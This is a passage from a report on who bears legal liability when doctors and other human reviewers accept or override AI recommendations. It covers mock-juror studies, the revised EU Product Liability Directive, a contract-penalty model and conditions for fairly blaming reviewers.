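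The main reply to Elish is that professional responsibility gives the reviewer a reason to look closely. A physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". A doctor who believes this has a strong motive to examine the patient personally. The flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also suggests that accountability can reduce automation bias.

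Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But fear of blame can make a nurse study the screen harder without giving her the information the screen leaves out. It may also make her follow the tool, if she expects more blame for disagreeing with it than for following it.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

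Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with the ovarian cancer case in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed responses from 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each person read one of four versions of the case, in which the tool recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

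Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| Tool recommends | Doctor gives | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
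|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave either dose scored 1.22 points higher if the tool had recommended it, while giving the standard dose added 0.68 points. Doctors therefore had a legal incentive to agree with the tool, and their greatest risk came from overriding it to give unusual treatment. This is worrying because a human reviewer is supposed to notice when a patient needs unusual treatment.

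If the tool recommends an unusual dose, a doctor cannot count on protecting herself by rejecting the advice. In 2023, people rated accepting and rejecting such advice about equally. The overall benefit of agreeing with the tool had also fallen to 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, perhaps because attitudes had changed or the samples differed.

Court-appointed medical experts strongly influence malpractice cases in Germany, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians rated accepting a standard recommendation at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. Professional training therefore did not remove the penalty for disagreeing with the tool.

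A doctor should still override advice that she thinks is dangerous, even if she cares only about her legal risk. Suppose following the tool has a 20% chance of injuring the patient, and she would be liable in 30% of those cases. Her risk of liability is 6%. If overriding the tool has only a 5% chance of causing injury, her risk is 3%, even if she would be liable in 60% of those cases. The experiments measure only liability after an injury, so they leave out the lawsuits that a good override prevents.

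### How mock jurors judge missed scans

Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that some participants read about a radiologist working without AI, while others learned that an AI tool had also missed the abnormality or had found it. Some also learned how often the tool was wrong. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient or family, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

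| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the radiologist did worse when AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used. When AI had also missed the bleed, she did slightly better than with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. A radiologist therefore has an incentive to accept the tool's alarms, but cannot rely on its all-clear results to protect her.

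That incentive could help patients by making her look again at every flagged scan. But if she accepts every alarm, she no longer filters out the false ones. If half of the alarms are false, half of the patients who have further tests or treatment because of them won't have the abnormality.

Telling participants the error rates helped the radiologist, though less in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests that without those rates, people tend to think of AI as "magic". A hospital should therefore record the tool's error rates at the time of each decision, so that a court can judge how much weight an alarm deserved.

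How a radiologist reads a scan also affects how people judge her. In a follow-up published in March 2026, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, but only 53% did when she read it twice. She made the same mistake in both scenarios, so the second reading reduced the blame but did not help the patient. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

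These experiments simplify real trials, in which jurors hear competing experts. Many claims also settle before a jury decides, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do, so these attitudes could affect those claims too.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to sue the maker of a tool. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and treats AI providers as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

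Courts can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim against it is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise (Cutajar, 2026, *Defective By Design*). This matters for AI because a patient usually cannot examine how a tool reached its recommendation.

A wrong recommendation does not automatically make a tool defective. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the general test for a defect as whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A maker might argue that people should expect its tool to be safe only with the human review described in the instructions. A patient could reply that a tool is defective if trained reviewers cannot catch its mistakes. Courts will have to decide how much a maker may rely on the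 reviewer.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December, so a hospital's existing tools mostly stay under the 1985 rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial later modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its national law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by early December, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

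Services generally fall outside the directive, so it does not make a doctor or care assessor strictly liable for a mistaken review. A patient who blames the reviewer must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease problems of evidence in such claims, but dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025.

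Patients in the EU will therefore have new help with evidence when they sue the maker, but not the reviewer. This may lead more of them to sue the maker, which would partly counter the tendency Elish describes. The United Kingdom may follow, as its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article also reported that the regulator of British doctors had received referrals about misuse of AI. But Tacconelli and colleagues considered real negligence cases involving medical AI too few to study, so they used invented ones. It therefore remains uncertain how courts will divide responsibility between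 reviewers, employers and makers.

### A model of contract penalties

A contract can also make a company answer for human review. Suppose a company sells expert work produced by AI and promises that skilled people can step in when the AI fails. The client cannot easily check this. The company can back its promise by agreeing to pay a large sum if the work fails, since a company without capable people would have to pay too often. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models how large a payment the courts would enforce.

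Let *v* be the value of the job, *L* the promised payment and *θ* the probability that the client can prove a failure. To cover the client's loss on average, *L* must be at least *v*/*θ*. If courts enforce payments of up to *m* times *v*, the promise can cover the loss only when *m* ≥ 1/*θ*. A client who can prove half of all failures therefore needs a promised payment of at least twice the job's value, and the company must be able to afford it.

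In Bauer's model, *m* depends on what the market expects. English courts can enforce a payment larger than the loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would count keeping capable people available as such an interest, but only if large payments actually distinguish companies that have them from companies that do not. The expected multiple then moves towards:

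1 + *λF*(min(*m*, *ℓ*))

Here *λ* is the most that courts would add to ordinary compensation, *ℓ* is the largest multiple the company can afford, and *F* is the share of cases in which a given multiple is enough.

With Bauer's values for England, the tipping point is 1.77 times ordinary compensation. Above it, courts keep enforcing large payments. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough and companies can no longer afford that much, payments fall to ordinary compensation and stay there for a very long time, even after insurance returns.

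The model does not cover fines or discipline for an individual reviewer, so 1.77 is not a safe limit on them. Bauer chose the values from legal sources and his own earlier work rather than estimating them from market data, and he knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Software has checked part of the proof, but this does not show that the assumptions are true. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

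If better records let a client prove 80% of failures instead of 50%, the payment needed falls from 2 to 1.25 times the job's value. An organisation that pays an outside company to review recommendations should therefore require both good records and a penalty clause.

### When is it fair to hold a reviewer responsible?

Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI tool, such as one that detects sepsis early, and turns its physicians into "controllers" who only check the output. Because checking seems quick, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. Most physicians would probably end up accepting whatever the tool recommends. If one of them approved a wrong all-clear and the patient died, it would be unfair to blame her alone.

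A clinic has to give a reviewer enough time to check each recommendation before it can hold her responsible for harm. If a proper review takes ten minutes and she had 20 patients an hour, the manager who set the caseload should answer for the rushed approval.

She also needs evidence from outside the tool and a warning about its known weaknesses. If the clinic knew the tool often missed sepsis in patients on a particular drug but did not tell her, the clinic is responsible for her not knowing.

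A reviewer has to have the authority to reject the output and act on her own judgement without being punished. For example, it is unfair to hold Australia's aged care assessors responsible for a funding level that the rules forbid them to correct.

Finally, the clinic needs a record of what the radiologist saw, what she decided and why. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians who accept or reject a recommendation record a reason other than the fact that the system produced it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already keep permanent records of AI findings on their images. If a hospital keeps the AI's alarm but not the radiologist's reason for rejecting it, a jury will see that she disagreed with the tool but not why.

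An organisation that cannot give reviewers the time, information and authority to reject a dangerous recommendation should accept responsibility in writing for the tool's mistakes, and should not discipline staff for failing to catch them. A patient could still sue the reviewer, so the organisation should also promise to cover the reviewer's legal costs and any compensation she has to pay. If the reviewer had all three, and the record shows that she approved a dangerous dose without opening the patient's file, the organisation can fairly hold her responsible.
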